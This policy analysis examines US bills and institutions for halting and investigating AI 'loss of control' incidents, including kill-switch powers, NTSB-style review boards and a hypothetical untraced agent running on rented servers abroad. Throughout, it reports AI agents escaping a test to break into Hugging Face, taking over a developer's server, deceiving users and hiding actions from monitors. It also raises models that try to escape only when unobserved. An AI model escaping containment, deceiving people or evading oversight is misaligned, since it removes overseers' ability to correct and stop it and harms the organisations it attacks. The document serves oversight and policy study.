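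The bill would make developers report many more incidents than the Secretary could act on. Developers would have 72 hours to report any "loss of control" of a frontier model to the under secretary, even if it harmed nobody. California's law requires a report in such cases only if someone is killed or injured. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, welcomes the pressure this would put on developers but warns that reports could fall either because a developer trained its model to stop trying to escape or because it accidentally trained the model to try only when nobody is watching.

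The under secretary would also license private assessors, called independent verification organisations, and the very largest developers would each have to hire one. An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have up to 72 hours to tell the Secretary. That is far too slow for agents like those at Hugging Face, though it might be fast enough for a danger found before a model's release.

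Of the six response tasks, the bill does least on notifying victims. It doesn't require the developer or the under secretary to tell a company that an agent has broken into its systems. Only staff with a specific need to know could see incident reports, and the bill doesn't require them to alert CISA.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Moran would give the power to halt a model to the Department of Homeland Security, which would use it through CISA. This would give CISA the authority over developers that it lacks.

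The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, and companies that earned at least $500 million from such systems in the previous year. It would require developers to be able to stop their own models, and the department could then order a company to stop one. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the company would still switch off the model, and officials would get no direct access to its servers. They could check that it had obeyed by inspecting its records or visiting the site.

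A "covered incident" can be much smaller than the FRONTIER Act's catastrophe. It includes:

- sabotaging or interfering with a lawful instruction to shut down
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- hiding an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system
- pursuing a goal that neither the developer nor the operator intended.

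The third kind would cover a commercial coding agent that deleted one line from a log to hide a mistake. The department's response would have to be proportionate, so the department could hardly shut down the whole model for that. But an order would have no end date, and the bill has no rule on when the department must lift it. A company's petition would fail automatically if the department didn't answer it within five days. The FRONTIER Act's time limits and duty to rescind an order would protect a developer that has fixed the problem much better.

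The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and operating records after an order, and the department could subpoena documents and testimony. These powers would help investigators find the cause without the developer's consent. But companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident, so the department might hear about it from the victim first.

### Would either bill have stopped the Hugging Face agents?

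Lieu said the Hugging Face breach showed the need for mandatory safeguards, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), an article on his office's website. Yet his bill might not have covered the breach, because an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test. The bill's text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, so the drafters probably weren't thinking of agents that escape a test.

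The department could argue that attacking a real company is no longer testing. The bill slightly supports this argument by defining red-teaming as work in a "controlled environment", but it does not define "other structured testing". Many of the year's other control incidents, including the false police tip, also began in tests or training. Congress could fix this easily by ending the exemption once an agent affects anyone outside the test.

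The FRONTIER Act has no such exemption for its emergency orders, and it covers models that a developer uses only in-house. The Secretary would have had to argue that agents with deep access to Hugging Face might cause $1 billion in damage, perhaps by tampering with models that thousands of companies download. That argument is plausible, though the agents don't seem to have tampered with any public models. A court could overturn a final order only if it was unlawful or unreasonable, so careful written reasons might have been enough to uphold it.

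OpenAI had already stopped the test by the time anyone knew whose agents they were. An order would have been most useful two weeks earlier, when OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over one of its own servers. If officials had known, they could have required better isolation before OpenAI resumed testing, and that might have prevented the breach. But one compromised server was probably too small a danger for the FRONTIER Act to cover, and the Kill Switch Act's exemption for testing would have applied most strongly to a problem inside OpenAI's own network.

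Neither bill would have clearly allowed the most important halt. A smaller power would have been more useful, such as letting an official pause one test for a few days after a reported escape.

### Asking a judge first

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which the Commerce Department could halt a model only by asking the federal district court in Washington to order its suspension. No federal body other than the court could suspend a model by itself. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* and Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, both drawing on Politico, report a threshold of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, much like the FRONTIER Act's.

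Politicians would find it harder to pressure a judge than a cabinet secretary, and courts can issue emergency orders within about a day. But the department would need enough evidence to persuade the judge, and in the first hours most of that evidence would be on the developer's machines. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in making its own models harder to switch off, especially after the June directive.

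A compromise would let an official order a halt of two or three days and require a judge to approve anything longer. ARI (2026), a policy framework from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes something similar. It would let the government intervene when existing standards haven't kept up with a threat, subject to "prompt judicial review", and 45 days is too long to count as prompt.

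### Bills on reporting and testing

Several other bills would give the government more information but no power to halt a model. The AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to report an incident to the Commerce Department. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act, introduced on 21 July, would set up a framework for testing models before release and a voluntary system for reporting safety incidents, according to Lau and colleagues. Developers can already report voluntarily under the October practices, so the testing framework would probably add more than the reporting system.

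The Stop Rogue AI Act, which two House members announced in September, would ask NIST to develop ways to discover and control agents. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* says the resulting guidelines would cover tracking agents and verifying who built them. These guidelines could help a victim like Hugging Face as much as a power to halt models would, because nobody can order a developer to stop an agent without knowing who the developer is.

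A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would go further by requiring developers to take part in an Energy Department evaluation programme before releasing their most powerful models. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* notes that some of the tests would be classified. The department could demand a model's weights and code, which CAISI cannot do. But a condition on release would not by itself stop an in-house model from escaping a test.

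### A watchdog paid for by the industry

In July, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering an independent regulator to check the safety of AI models with help from the industry. The regulator would be based on FINRA, a private body that brokers pay for and have to obey, under the SEC's supervision.

This arrangement would have a large advantage over a government office in hiring, because a body funded by developers could pay close to what they pay and compete for the specialists CAISSI struggles to hire. It could probably also write technical rules faster than a federal agency.

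A private AI watchdog modeled on FINRA would be less suitable for ordering a halt. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a broker before the SEC had reviewed the decision, partly because of doubts about giving a private body so much power. An AI watchdog might face a similar delay whenever it tried to stop a model against the developer's wishes. It would also get most of its money from a handful of developers, so losing the support of one would hurt it more than losing one member would hurt FINRA, which has thousands.

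The administration has not publicly committed itself to the idea. The White House Accord serves some of the same purposes without creating a regulator.

### The case for a new office

The clearest reason to create a new office is that one official would be accountable for the response. Neither Directive 41 nor the October practices created such a post. Victims and foreign governments could contact a single office, and Congress would know whom to question if the response failed.

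CISA mostly employs people who understand networks, while CAISI mostly employs people who understand models. The new office could also hire both, along with a few emergency managers, so that it would not have to borrow staff during an incident.

Supporters also want one office to have both the expertise and the power to act. Under ARI's plan, the government would examine each developer from the outset, so officials would already know its models and safety practices when something went wrong. They could then order a narrow restriction where less informed officials might shut down everything. But developers might report fewer near-misses to an office that could halt their models, as they might if CAISSI had that power.

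Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary would be a regulator who is useful in an emergency but does not lead the response. The under secretary would receive reports and understand the models, but the Secretary could ignore that official's advice when ordering a halt. CISA and the FBI would keep their present jobs, and nobody would have to coordinate the three.

### Would it take years to build?

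The office would start with very little. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates the under secretary in one line of its definitions. The bill provides no budget and no special power to hire experts, and it lets the office charge fees only for a small part of its work. The post adds that the bill doesn't mention CAISSI.

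Obernolte and Trahan's earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have given CAISSI a much larger budget and let the centre pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale allows, according to a list of questions and answers from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).

Two earlier cases suggest that the office itself could be set up sooner than "years" implies. The Biden administration announced CAISSI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, in November 2023 and named its director three months later. The institute published its first test of a new model in November 2024, about a year after the announcement. It had no founding law and little money, so the under secretary might manage roughly the same pace under the FRONTIER Act as written.

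CISA took much less time to set up. Congress created it in November 2018 by turning an existing part of the Department of Homeland Security into an agency, so it began with experienced staff, a budget and a director. The slowest step was passing the bill, which took Congress about 16 months. The Secretary of Commerce could probably do something similar by moving CAISI's staff into the new office. This might not need another law, because the executive branch set up CAISI.

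The objection is stronger for rules. The FRONTIER Act would give the under secretary 180 days to finish three sets of regulations. CISA, by comparison, has been working on its incident-reporting rule since 2022. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that the main requirements in one blueprint for federal AI rules, including tests for severe risks and outside audits, depend on methods that don't yet exist. The under secretary would face the same problem in deciding what an assessor should check.

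But the Secretary could issue a halt order without those rules, as soon as the act became law and an under secretary was in place to consult. The government could therefore have the legal power within days but lack the experts to use it well for a year or more. In the meantime, CAISSI would have to provide most of the advice.

### Specialists, rivals and political misuse

The shortage of specialists may last longer than a year. The new office would recruit from the same few people as CAISSI, METR and the developers, so its first hires might weaken CAISSI. Better pay would help, but it could hardly match a leading developer's. Merging CAISSI into the office would at least stop the two from competing for staff.

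Rivalry with existing agencies is a more immediate problem, because the two bills conflict. The FRONTIER Act would make an order from the Secretary of Commerce the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, confirms this intention. If Congress passed both bills unchanged, Homeland Security could still act on smaller incidents, but a developer could challenge its order in the most dangerous cases. Lawyers would then argue about which department was in charge while the agent was still running. Congress would need to choose one department or specify when each could act.

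The most serious objection is that a president could use a halt power to punish a company. Anthropic had already quarrelled with the Pentagon when Commerce issued the June directive. Under the FRONTIER Act, a Secretary with a similar motive would need to claim an imminent catastrophic risk, but could go up to 45 days without having to defend the claim in court. The department would have to send a provisional order to Congress within three days but would not have to publish it. A Secretary might also decline to halt a dangerous model because its developer had friends in the White House, which would be just as worrying.

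However, officials can already pressure developers without these protections. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* claims that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". ARI wants a new law, so it has a reason to emphasise this, but the June directive shows that the danger is real. A law requiring written reasons, time limits and appeals would be better than another private letter, as long as officials could not easily avoid it. The FRONTIER Act's ban on other routes would help only partly, since an official could say that an order was about exports rather than catastrophe.

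The best protection would be to limit the first order to a few days, publish it once it is safe, and let a judge review it before any extension. Anyone who refuses a request from CISA or CAISI for a halt should also have to explain why in writing, which neither bill requires.

### Where the bills stand after the elections

None of the proposals has become law. Any bill that the current Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

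The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July, with some parts going to the science committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and possibly a full House vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). That schedule now looks optimistic. Politico reported that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes (cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Her version would override only state laws that are less strict, and it would require developers to report more incidents.

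Lieu said in August that Congress needed to pass the Kill Switch Act this year, according to *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), on his office's website. The bill is still a proposal. Moran now helps lead a new House group on AI safety, which has more than two dozen members. The group plans to assess the causes of AI incidents quickly and advise Congress on how to react. It could be a useful source of support for the bill but has no power over developers.

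The SAFE AI Act is at the earliest stage, because its sponsors are still asking experts for advice on the text. They describe it as "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws, an approach that may suit the new Congress better than the original FRONTIER Act would. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* reports that Warner introduced another AI security bill with two fellow Democrats before the elections.

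The elections made a new law more likely. Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. President Trump, who has called the idea of AI destroying the world a "hoax", could also veto a bill. Even if every Democrat voted to override him, about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate would have to join them.

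Democrats may also disagree about which committee should handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, has not ruled out a special committee, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own committees' jurisdiction. Government agencies have a similar problem deciding which of them should handle AI.

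## An independent investigation board

An official who has halted a model needs to know fairly soon whether it is safe to restart. Working out why the model misbehaved takes longer, and the answer may embarrass the government if, for example, CAISSI tested the model and missed the problem or CISA overlooked an early report. Several members of Congress therefore want a separate board to investigate serious incidents, with no role in the emergency response and no power to punish anyone.

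### Why keep the inquiry separate?

The people running a response tend to stop asking questions once the systems are working again. Prosecutors stop when they decide nobody committed a crime, which could happen early in a control incident because nobody told the agent to misbehave. Neither group has to find out why OpenAI's on-call staff advised on 27 June that the test could continue, but someone trying to prevent the next breach does. The staff will probably speak more freely to an investigator who can't fine their employer.

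Separation may require engineers to answer the same questions twice, and victims may see a report that doesn't assign blame as an excuse. But victims can still sue, and prosecutors can still bring charges.

### How the US transport board works

The usual model is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and other serious transport accidents. Congress set it up within the Department of Transportation in 1967, then made it fully independent in 1974 so that it could criticise the department. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms, with no more than three from the same party. About 400 staff do most of the work.

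NTSB investigators can enter an accident site, take wreckage and inspect records without a company's consent, and the board can subpoena documents and witnesses. Its inquiry takes priority over those of other federal agencies unless the attorney general, after consulting the board's chair, finds signs of an intentional crime, in which case the FBI takes over. A similar rule would have suited the Hugging Face breach. The FBI would have led while everyone suspected a human attacker, and a safety board would have taken over once OpenAI recognised its own agents.

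The board relies on companies for much of its technical knowledge. Under its "party system", it invites organisations whose products or staff were involved in an accident to send specialists. After a plane crash, these organisations might include the airline, the aircraft's manufacturer, the pilots' union and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation. The specialists help collect the facts, but the board's staff write the analysis. Companies can't send lawyers or insurers.

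Manufacturers have an interest in the result, so the board has to enforce its rules. In 2011 it removed American Airlines from an inquiry because the airline had copied data from a flight recorder before handing it over. In 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to investigative information after the company gave reporters unpublished details about a panel that had blown off an Alaska Airlines plane.

Nobody may use the board's reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. This makes it easier for a company to help find the cause, since victims can't cite the board's conclusions against it in court. Courts can still admit the investigators' separate factual reports, which in an AI case might give victims their first reliable account of what the agent did.

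The NTSB keeps teams on call, but fire crews and police run the rescue. The FAA, not the NTSB, can ground aircraft, issue safety rules and fine airlines. The NTSB makes recommendations, which the transportation secretary must answer within 90 days and may reject. An AI board on this model would do only two of the six response tasks, finding the cause and publishing lessons.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

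The United States has tried something like this for computer security. In 2021 President Biden ordered the government to create a board modelled on the NTSB (PubKGroup, *Biden Calls for NTSB-Style Investigation of Cybersecurity Incidents*). The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in February 2022. Its members were senior government officials and private-sector security experts, who served part-time while keeping their normal jobs. The board had no subpoena power.

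Its best-known report, published in April 2024, examined a 2023 breach of Microsoft's Exchange Online email service. Hackers linked to the Chinese government used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge the digital passes that let people into their accounts. They got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The State Department, a customer, noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did.

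The board found that the intrusion was preventable and blamed a series of avoidable errors at Microsoft, whose security culture it called inadequate. It also found that Microsoft did not know how the hackers had obtained the key, and had left an inaccurate public explanation uncorrected for months. The board produced this severe report without subpoena power, but Microsoft had cooperated, and it sells a great deal of software to the government. A company that depended less on government sales might have refused to cooperate.

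The Trump administration dismissed the board's members in January 2025, midway through an investigation into Chinese hacking (Hanson, 2026, *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*). Four Democratic senators later asked the homeland security secretary to restore the board (ExecutiveGov, *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group*), but it was still empty in November 2026.

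#### What went wrong

The board's legal basis was weak because it existed by executive order, so the administration could remove all its members without asking Congress. DHS wanted a firmer basis, and its *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) would have written the board into the Homeland Security Act. Senators discussed the board's future at a hearing in January 2024 (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *The Cyber Safety Review Board*, 2024), but Congress did not pass the bill.

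Conflicts of interest were harder to avoid, because the people who know most about cloud security often work for cloud companies. The deputy chair, Heather Adkins, was a Google executive and stood aside from the Microsoft review. That was the right decision, but it left the board without one of its most experienced members. The problem would be worse in AI, where there are fewer leading developers.

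The board was also exposed to politics from the start, because it was part of a department whose own agencies respond to cyber incidents. Biden ordered it to begin with the SolarWinds espionage campaign, in which hackers had broken into several federal departments, including DHS. It reviewed a flaw in widely used software instead. There may have been good reasons for the change, but an independent board could have defended it more easily.

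A statute would not solve all of this. Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board by law, yet Trump removed three of its members in January 2025 and left it without a quorum. He also dismissed the NTSB's vice-chairman that May, although the law limits the removal of members. However, the NTSB kept its budget, powers and permanent staff, so its investigations could continue, whereas the Cyber Safety Review Board had little left without its members.

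The gap became more obvious in November 2026, when Microsoft's email service, the nation's air traffic system, several banks and a classified NSA network all had failures within six days. KSL's *Takeaways from Mullin's testimony on cyber outages, the Texas-LSU flight and immigration* reports that the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, told Congress the outages were separate and caused by maintenance and technical changes. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, a republished Wall Street Journal story, links a string of outages to patches for weaknesses that AI had found. The two explanations are compatible, since a patch is a technical change, but there was no independent body to tell the public this. Hanson points out that the affected institutions largely investigated themselves.

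### The House and Senate bills

On 18 November, Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would fill the gap by creating a cyber and AI review board. The bill came amid the outages, according to *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

The bill would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA. The board would investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI or cyber terrorism, and recommend ways to prevent future ones. Its members would have to approve each investigation by majority vote. It could not regulate anyone or assign civil or criminal liability. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* adds that the bill has rules on membership, conflicts of interest, access to information and the protection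 of sensitive material.

Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, had proposed a more powerful board on 24 September. It would investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and failures of oversight at companies like OpenAI (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*).

| | NTSB | Cyber Safety Review Board | ROOT CAUSE Act | Markey's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where it sits | Independent | DHS | CISA | Independent |
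| Members | Five, confirmed by the Senate | Part-time officials and private experts | Number not stated | Five, confirmed by the Senate |
| Can it subpoena evidence? | Yes | No | Not stated | Yes |
| Can it punish anyone? | No | No | No | No |

Putting the board inside CISA would repeat the arrangement that Congress abandoned for the NTSB in 1974. CISA helps victims of break-ins, so the board would often have to judge CISA's own work. The AI INSIGHT Act, another bill from the same day, would make this more likely. It would require agencies to know which AI agents they have on federal civilian networks, limit each one's access, monitor it and be able to shut it off. CISA would provide guidance and technical help, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. If an AI agent misbehaved after an agency had followed that guidance, the board would have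 to say whether the guidance was wrong.

The AI INSIGHT Act's sponsor, Matt Van Epps, described each agent as "a new potential target for adversaries". That concern is about attacks on agents rather than agents acting on their own, but the same monitoring and off switch would help with both.

The majority vote is another weakness. The NTSB has a legal duty to investigate civil aviation accidents, so its members can't vote to avoid an awkward one. An AI board should probably have a similar duty whenever a developer's agent breaks into another organisation's systems, and be free to choose which smaller incidents to investigate.

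Markey's bill does more to address near-misses. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* describes a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting events that could have disrupted important systems or exposed sensitive information. NASA has run a similar system for pilots since 1976. It removes names from the reports, and the FAA normally waives its penalty for an honest mistake that a pilot reports within 10 days. Developers would probably want similar protection before reporting an agent that nearly escaped.

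Both bills are about cyber incidents. The Hugging Face breach would fit either board's work, but the false police tip in Philadelphia and the visa forms probably would not.

The new Congress may prefer to investigate developers itself. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that House Democrats are planning inquiries into AI companies, while Republicans complain that the government isn't enforcing existing laws. Markey joked on election day that his party would need "to plant new forests" for its subpoenas, according to Lau and colleagues. Committees can compel testimony, and their hearings get attention. But committees have few people who could read an agent's transcripts, and their priorities change with elections.

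### Could a board get the weights and logs?

A board with subpoena power could demand a model's weights, but taking a copy would rarely be wise, because the board would need expensive computers to run it and would have to protect it from theft. The NTSB often tests damaged parts at the manufacturer's factory, with its own staff supervising. An AI board could likewise direct tests on the developer's machines. It would also need the original test environment, because investigators could not tell from the weights alone that many of the Hugging Face agents had impossible tasks.

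A subpoena can't recover records that no longer exist. In the Alaska Airlines case, the cockpit recorder had taped over the relevant two hours, and Boeing could not produce records of the work on the panel. Congress has since required recorders that keep 25 hours. The law should likewise require AI developers to keep transcripts, training records and old versions of models for a fixed period. The voluntary October practices include some of these measures.

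Transcripts from everyday use would contain users' private messages. The NTSB has a similar problem with cockpit recordings. The law forbids it to publish the recordings, but it may release written transcripts of the relevant parts. An AI board could follow the same rule.

Aviation's international rules also work well when the victims are foreign. The country where a crash happens normally leads the investigation, and the country where the plane was made may send a representative with advisers from the manufacturer. Under similar rules, Australia would have led the investigation in the Medicare case, and an American official would have brought in OpenAI's engineers. Governments would have to agree on such rules for AI, and Australia would still have depended on the United States to compel a company that refused to help.

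### Who would do the investigating?

Developers now mostly investigate their own agents' break-ins. SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* notes that critics consider this a conflict of interest. Developers have invited outsiders such as METR to investigate, but the outsiders needed the developers' consent and, for the Hugging Face study, free access to AI models. A public board should have the money to pay for that access.

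The board would need permanent staff who hold no shares in developers and can't go straight from an investigation to a job at the company they investigated. Borrowing experts is quicker, and another of the November bills would let CISA recruit them from universities, national laboratories and private companies. But a Google engineer on loan would be an awkward choice to investigate OpenAI, just as Adkins would have been for Microsoft. Such experts would be more useful under the party system, where OpenAI's engineers could explain their model and Hugging Face's could explain the damage, while the board's own staff interpreted the evidence.

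That still requires enough staff to notice when a developer's explanation is wrong. A board could start small, since METR and Redwood Research managed with three people, but a team that size could hardly investigate several large incidents at once.

### Could it report in time?

The Cyber Safety Review Board published its Microsoft report more than nine months after the State Department noticed the intrusion. A full NTSB investigation usually takes one to two years. Anthropic went from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 within a few months in 2026. OpenAI shut down the research model behind the Hugging Face breach before any outside researcher had reported on it.

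Investigators can still learn useful lessons from an old model. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber had changed the software by the time the NTSB published its conclusions 20 months later, but the NTSB also found that Uber had managed the risks of testing badly and that the state had supervised it too little. Its recommendations therefore applied to anyone testing such cars on public roads, whatever software they used. The impossible tasks and missed warnings at OpenAI are problems of the same kind.

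Some findings can't wait that long. The NTSB normally publishes a preliminary account of a plane crash within about a month, and it can make urgent recommendations before it finishes investigating. In January 2025, an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington. The NTSB recommended 41 days later that helicopters be kept off a dangerous route whenever planes were using certain runways, and the FAA adopted the restriction within days.

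METR and Redwood Research published their study 37 days after OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face, so a similar deadline seems realistic for an AI board's first factual report. A board should warn other developers sooner if it finds a fault their systems may share. A one-page warning about impossible tasks would have helped any company running a cybersecurity test in August, even if the full explanation took until the following spring.

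## A harder case: an agent running on rented servers in several countries

In nearly all the incidents of 2026, a developer or tester eventually recognised the agent as its own. An agent that nobody recognises would be harder to deal with, because most legal powers over AI apply to a known company.

In this hypothetical case, a small business in Ohio realises that the supplier it has been emailing is an AI agent, and complains to the American cloud company whose server sent the emails. The company confirms that an agent is running on a rented server, and learns that the same agent is running at hosting companies in the Netherlands and India. The agent is buying things online and offering strangers paid work. It hasn't hurt anyone or, as far as anyone knows, broken into a computer. Nobody knows who operates it.

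The agent could be a developer's test that went wrong, a system whose owner has stopped paying attention, or a tool that a criminal is using on purpose. Its payments and messages would make this a control incident only if the operator didn't want them, so nobody can classify the case on the first day. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix et al., 2025) sorts such events into three degrees of severity. This one would start in the mildest, "deviation", which covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience.

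### The first hours

The cloud company could call the FBI or CISA, but no federal law clearly requires it to call either. CISA's role is doubtful because renting a server is not an intrusion, so there may be no cyber incident. The FBI is the better first call because it also takes reports of online fraud, and an agent posing as a supplier may be involved in fraud.

In-Q-Tel (2026), a nonprofit investor that works for US intelligence agencies, warns in a guidebook that it can take weeks to understand why an AI system went wrong, so on the first day it is more useful to ask who rented the servers. Loris Degioanni of the security company Sysdig says in Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* that an agent's autonomy "always begins with something a human hands it", such as credentials or access. A person probably opened the first account, and the FBI can require the cloud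 company to preserve the account's records for 90 days without going to a judge. It would still need a subpoena, court order or warrant to read most of them.

India might have better records, because since 2022 it has required cloud companies to keep customers' verified names and addresses for five years. The US Commerce Department proposed identity checks on foreign cloud customers in January 2024 but had not made them compulsory by mid-2025.

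The NSA could check whether a foreign group it watches seems to be running the agent. Someone with the right clearances should also check whether the agent is working for the US government. An article in Just Security argues that the administration is probably open to letting private companies carry out AI cyber operations for it, including long-running ones. An FBI field office might not know about such an operation.

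Only the hosting companies could stop the agent this quickly, but stopping it immediately might be a mistake. In-Q-Tel advises organisations to decide in advance who makes decisions during an incident, and when to watch a system instead of interrupting it. Watching for a few hours might lead investigators to the operator, but more people could lose money in the meantime. If the American company acted alone, the agent would keep running in the other two countries. Ideally all three companies would copy their servers for investigators and then switch them off at the same moment, but no US official is responsible for arranging that.

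The FBI could help victims who had sent the agent money by asking banks to freeze the transfers, which works best in the first three days. CISA could offer little help unless the agent had also broken into a computer system.

Officials would also have to be careful about what they told the public. During the technology outages of November 2026, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News that an unnamed contact thought AI could be responsible. He also said he was 98% certain the outages weren't cyberattacks, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. The outages turned out to have ordinary causes. A lead body could at least decide who speaks for the government before officials give interviews.

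### What could make a hosting company act

The American cloud company might hesitate because the customer is paying and, if the agent turns out to belong to a legitimate business, that business could sue over the interruption. The government would then have five main ways to get the company to act.

The quickest option is to ask the hosting company to suspend the account. Hosting contracts normally let the company do this for abuse, and GitHub suspended the account of the UK AISI agent that was deceiving its users. But the company could refuse, and it could not simply give the FBI everything on the server, because federal privacy law generally stops cloud companies from volunteering customers' files to the government, with exceptions for cases such as a danger of death or serious injury.

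A court order is the most realistic way to compel the company. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion for cases where private firms won't act voluntarily, but warns that getting an order takes time. In a 2011 precedent, the Justice Department sued 13 unnamed defendants over Coreflood, a network of infected computers. A judge let officials take over the network's control servers and send infected machines in the United States a command to stop the program. So a court can act before anyone knows who is responsible. But with a neglected agent, there may be no crime to stop. Fraud requires intent, and the agent's owner may not have intended anything, whereas the Coreflood defendants were plainly thieves. A judge might accept the false emails as enough evidence of fraud for a short order, but less readily for a long one.

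Emergency economic powers look broader. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the president can block transactions involving foreign-owned property, even during an investigation, but must first declare an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad. That would be hard to justify for a few thousand dollars of odd purchases, and the power would not apply if the operator turned out to be American. The act also does not let the president regulate personal messages that transfer nothing of value, an exception that might protect some of the agent's emails. A 2015 order lets the Treasury freeze the assets of people behind serious cyberattacks from abroad, but officials would first have to identify those people.

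Communications law is an even worse fit. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close facilities for "wire communication", but only after proclaiming a war or a threat of war. Congress wrote it with telephones and telegraphs in mind, and lawyers would argue about whether a rented server counts as such a facility. Colgan and colleagues describe the legal authorities for forcing companies to disconnect a network as "ill-suited, untested, or both". Even a valid order would have to reach every company connecting the server to the internet.

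The Commerce Department could try export controls, as it did against Anthropic in June. It might forbid the cloud company from sending the model's weights abroad, but that would not stop the copies already running in two other countries. If anyone can download the model, the export rules would generally not cover it, because they exempt published software. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein called the June order a "standardless export letter", and using the same power against a hosting company would stretch that power further.

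Cutting off the electricity would be a poor substitute for any of these. Colgan and colleagues found that neither federal nor state officials could do so both quickly and lawfully. Backup generators or batteries might keep the servers running anyway, as on-site power did in two recent cases when data centres lost their grid connection. Cutting the power could also disrupt service for every other customer in the building. And running a model takes much less computing power than training one, so an agent could be running in many more places.

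The halt powers in the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, both now before Congress, would not help on the first day either. Officials would send their orders to the company responsible for the model, and nobody yet knows which company that is.

### The first three days

Suppose that by Wednesday a judge has ordered the American company to switch off its server and the Dutch company has agreed to do the same, but the Indian company hasn't answered.

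The FBI is in the best position to deal with this. It has staff at the US embassies in both countries, and the United States and the Netherlands belong to the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, whose members must keep a contact point open at all hours for urgent requests. India is not a member, and a formal request for evidence under its treaty with the United States could take months, so the FBI would have to hope that Indian officials acted on their own authority. If all three servers had belonged to one American company, investigators could have used a US warrant to obtain the records held abroad under the 2018 CLOUD Act. American courts cannot compel an Indian company that does no business in the United States to hand over its records.

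Investigators would now have a copy of the agent, so CAISSI could try to identify the model. It would probably need help from developers, because technical expertise in advanced AI is "concentrated in a handful of companies", according to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank. Since one of those companies may be the suspect, CAISSI would do better to ask several developers separately whether they recognise the model.

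Identifying the developer might not lead to anyone who can stop the agent. Colgan and colleagues imagine a similar case in which a developer licenses a model to a smaller firm, which adapts it and runs it on rented hardware. The developer controls neither the adapted agent nor the hardware, so it can't switch the agent off. If the model is free to download, there may be no customer list to check either.

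By this stage somebody would need to decide how hard to press India and when to warn the public. If the agent had broken into a computer, Directive 41 would give the FBI and CISA their usual roles. Otherwise the directive wouldn't apply, and the decision might go to the Super Intelligence Force. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The Force would still need the FBI to tell it what was happening.

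The number of victims might also be growing. People who accepted the agent's offers of work would need to know that they might not get paid and should stop following its instructions. The Federal Trade Commission could publish a consumer warning quickly, even though its investigations are slow.

### The first month

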